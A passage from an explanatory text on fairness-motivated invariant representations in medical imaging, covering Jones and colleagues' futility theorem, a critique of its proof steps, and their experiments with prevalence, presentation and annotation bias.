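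A hospital cannot tell from its records alone which source produced the correlation. A group's recorded disease rate could be 30% because its members are healthier or because doctors overlook their disease, and the two explanations favour different invariances. The hospital would need outside evidence, such as a second reading of a sample of images by doctors who do not know the patients' group.

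### The futility theorem

Jones and colleagues also ask whether hiding A can help when nothing changes between training and use. They compare a marginally invariant representation, Z_fair, with the representation of an ordinary model, Z_ord, and prove that Z_fair cannot have both of two attractive properties. It is effective if it removes information that the ordinary model would hold, so that

I(A; Z_ord) > 0 and I(A; Z_fair) = 0

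It is harmless if it loses nothing that helps to predict the label in the test data, so that

I(Y; Z_fair) = I(Y; X)

The argument runs as follows.

1. An ordinary model depends on exactly the features that it needs to predict Y.
2. A marginally invariant representation depends only on X_T, because X_A is related to A.
3. An ordinary representation is marginally invariant exactly when the training data are unbiased, meaning Y ⊥ X_A | X_T.
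4. By step 3, an effective Z_fair requires biased training data.
5. By step 2, a harmless Z_fair requires unbiased test data, because otherwise it would lack useful information in X_A.
6. If training and test data have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once.

Steps 2 and 3 do not always hold. An encoder can use X_A to cancel a group difference, as the lender's encoder did when it raised the approval rate in group 1. Step 3 fails when base rates differ. If X_T shows exactly who would repay, X_A adds nothing and the data count as unbiased, but the ordinary representation Z = Y still differs between the groups. Reimers and colleagues' ideal classifier is another counterexample.

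The conclusion still holds, because a shorter argument reaches it without either step. This argument uses a strict form of the first premise, in which the ordinary representation contains only the probability P(Y = 1 | X). If Z_fair is harmless, X adds nothing to it for predicting Y, so P(Y = 1 | X) is a function of Z_fair. Any function of a marginally invariant representation is also marginally invariant. The ordinary representation was therefore already invariant and had no information about the sensitive attribute to remove.

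The same argument also applies to conditional invariance. If Z_fair is independent of A within each class, so is everything computed from it, including the ordinary representation. So neither kind of invariance can improve on an ideal ordinary model when the data stay the same. Jones and colleagues prove only the marginal case, but suggest that results like the conditional one are possible.

If the input determines the label, only a marginal penalty can reduce accuracy, because the representation Z = Y already satisfies conditional invariance. Both penalties can reduce accuracy when the input leaves the label uncertain, as with the long and thin credit files.

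Real networks fall short of the ideal in the first premise because they can hold far more information about A than their task needs. Removing the surplus need not reduce performance, which may be why conditional alignment hardly reduced AUROC in most of Parikh and colleagues' tests. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that with too little training data, a penalty could help a model by reducing its reliance on irrelevant features.

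### Experiments with each source of difference

To test what happens when the data do change, Jones and colleagues used five medical imaging datasets, again in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and created one biased version for each source of difference by altering half of the positive examples in one group. They deleted these examples to change prevalence, blurred the images to change presentation, and relabelled them as negative to change annotation. They trained an ordinary model, a marginal adversary and Zhao and colleagues' class-wise method five times each on the original data and every biased version, for a total of 660 runs.

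When the training and test data were both unaltered, the marginal adversary matched or underperformed the ordinary model in both groups, as the theorem predicts. When it was trained on biased data and tested on unaltered data, the adversary raised accuracy for the altered group if the bias came from blurred images and group membership was easy to identify. It gave little benefit when the bias came from missing positives or wrong labels. For all three sources of bias, it did better when group membership was easier to identify, and it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups when membership was hard to identify.

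Invariance should work best for presentation differences like blurring. Unlike the difference between mild and severe disease, blurring is an artefact unrelated to how ill a patient is, so hiding it need not hide anything useful. The result for annotation may be weak partly because so many labels were wrong. In the earlier example, if half of group 1's positives had negative labels instead of a quarter, the average probability would be 45%, and even a model that could not tell the groups apart would miss the patient.

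The class-wise method showed the same trends as the marginal one, but this is weaker evidence against conditional invariance than it seems, because the experiments compare two training methods without establishing how much invariance either achieved. Jones and colleagues chose the penalty weights partly by checking that the adversary's accuracy did not exceed roughly the larger group's share of the data, a check that a weak adversary would also pass. They did not report results from newly trained probes, which would have tested whether the sensitive attribute could still be predicted from the representations.

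They also measured accuracy, which conditional invariance is not guaranteed to raise. When positives were missing, for instance, the images of the remaining patients in each class had the same distribution as before, so the class-wise adversary had no new difference to remove.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that artificial changes are unlikely to reproduce the complexity of real bias. A more realistic test would need naturally biased training data and unbiased test data, but a hospital with unbiased data could train on them instead.
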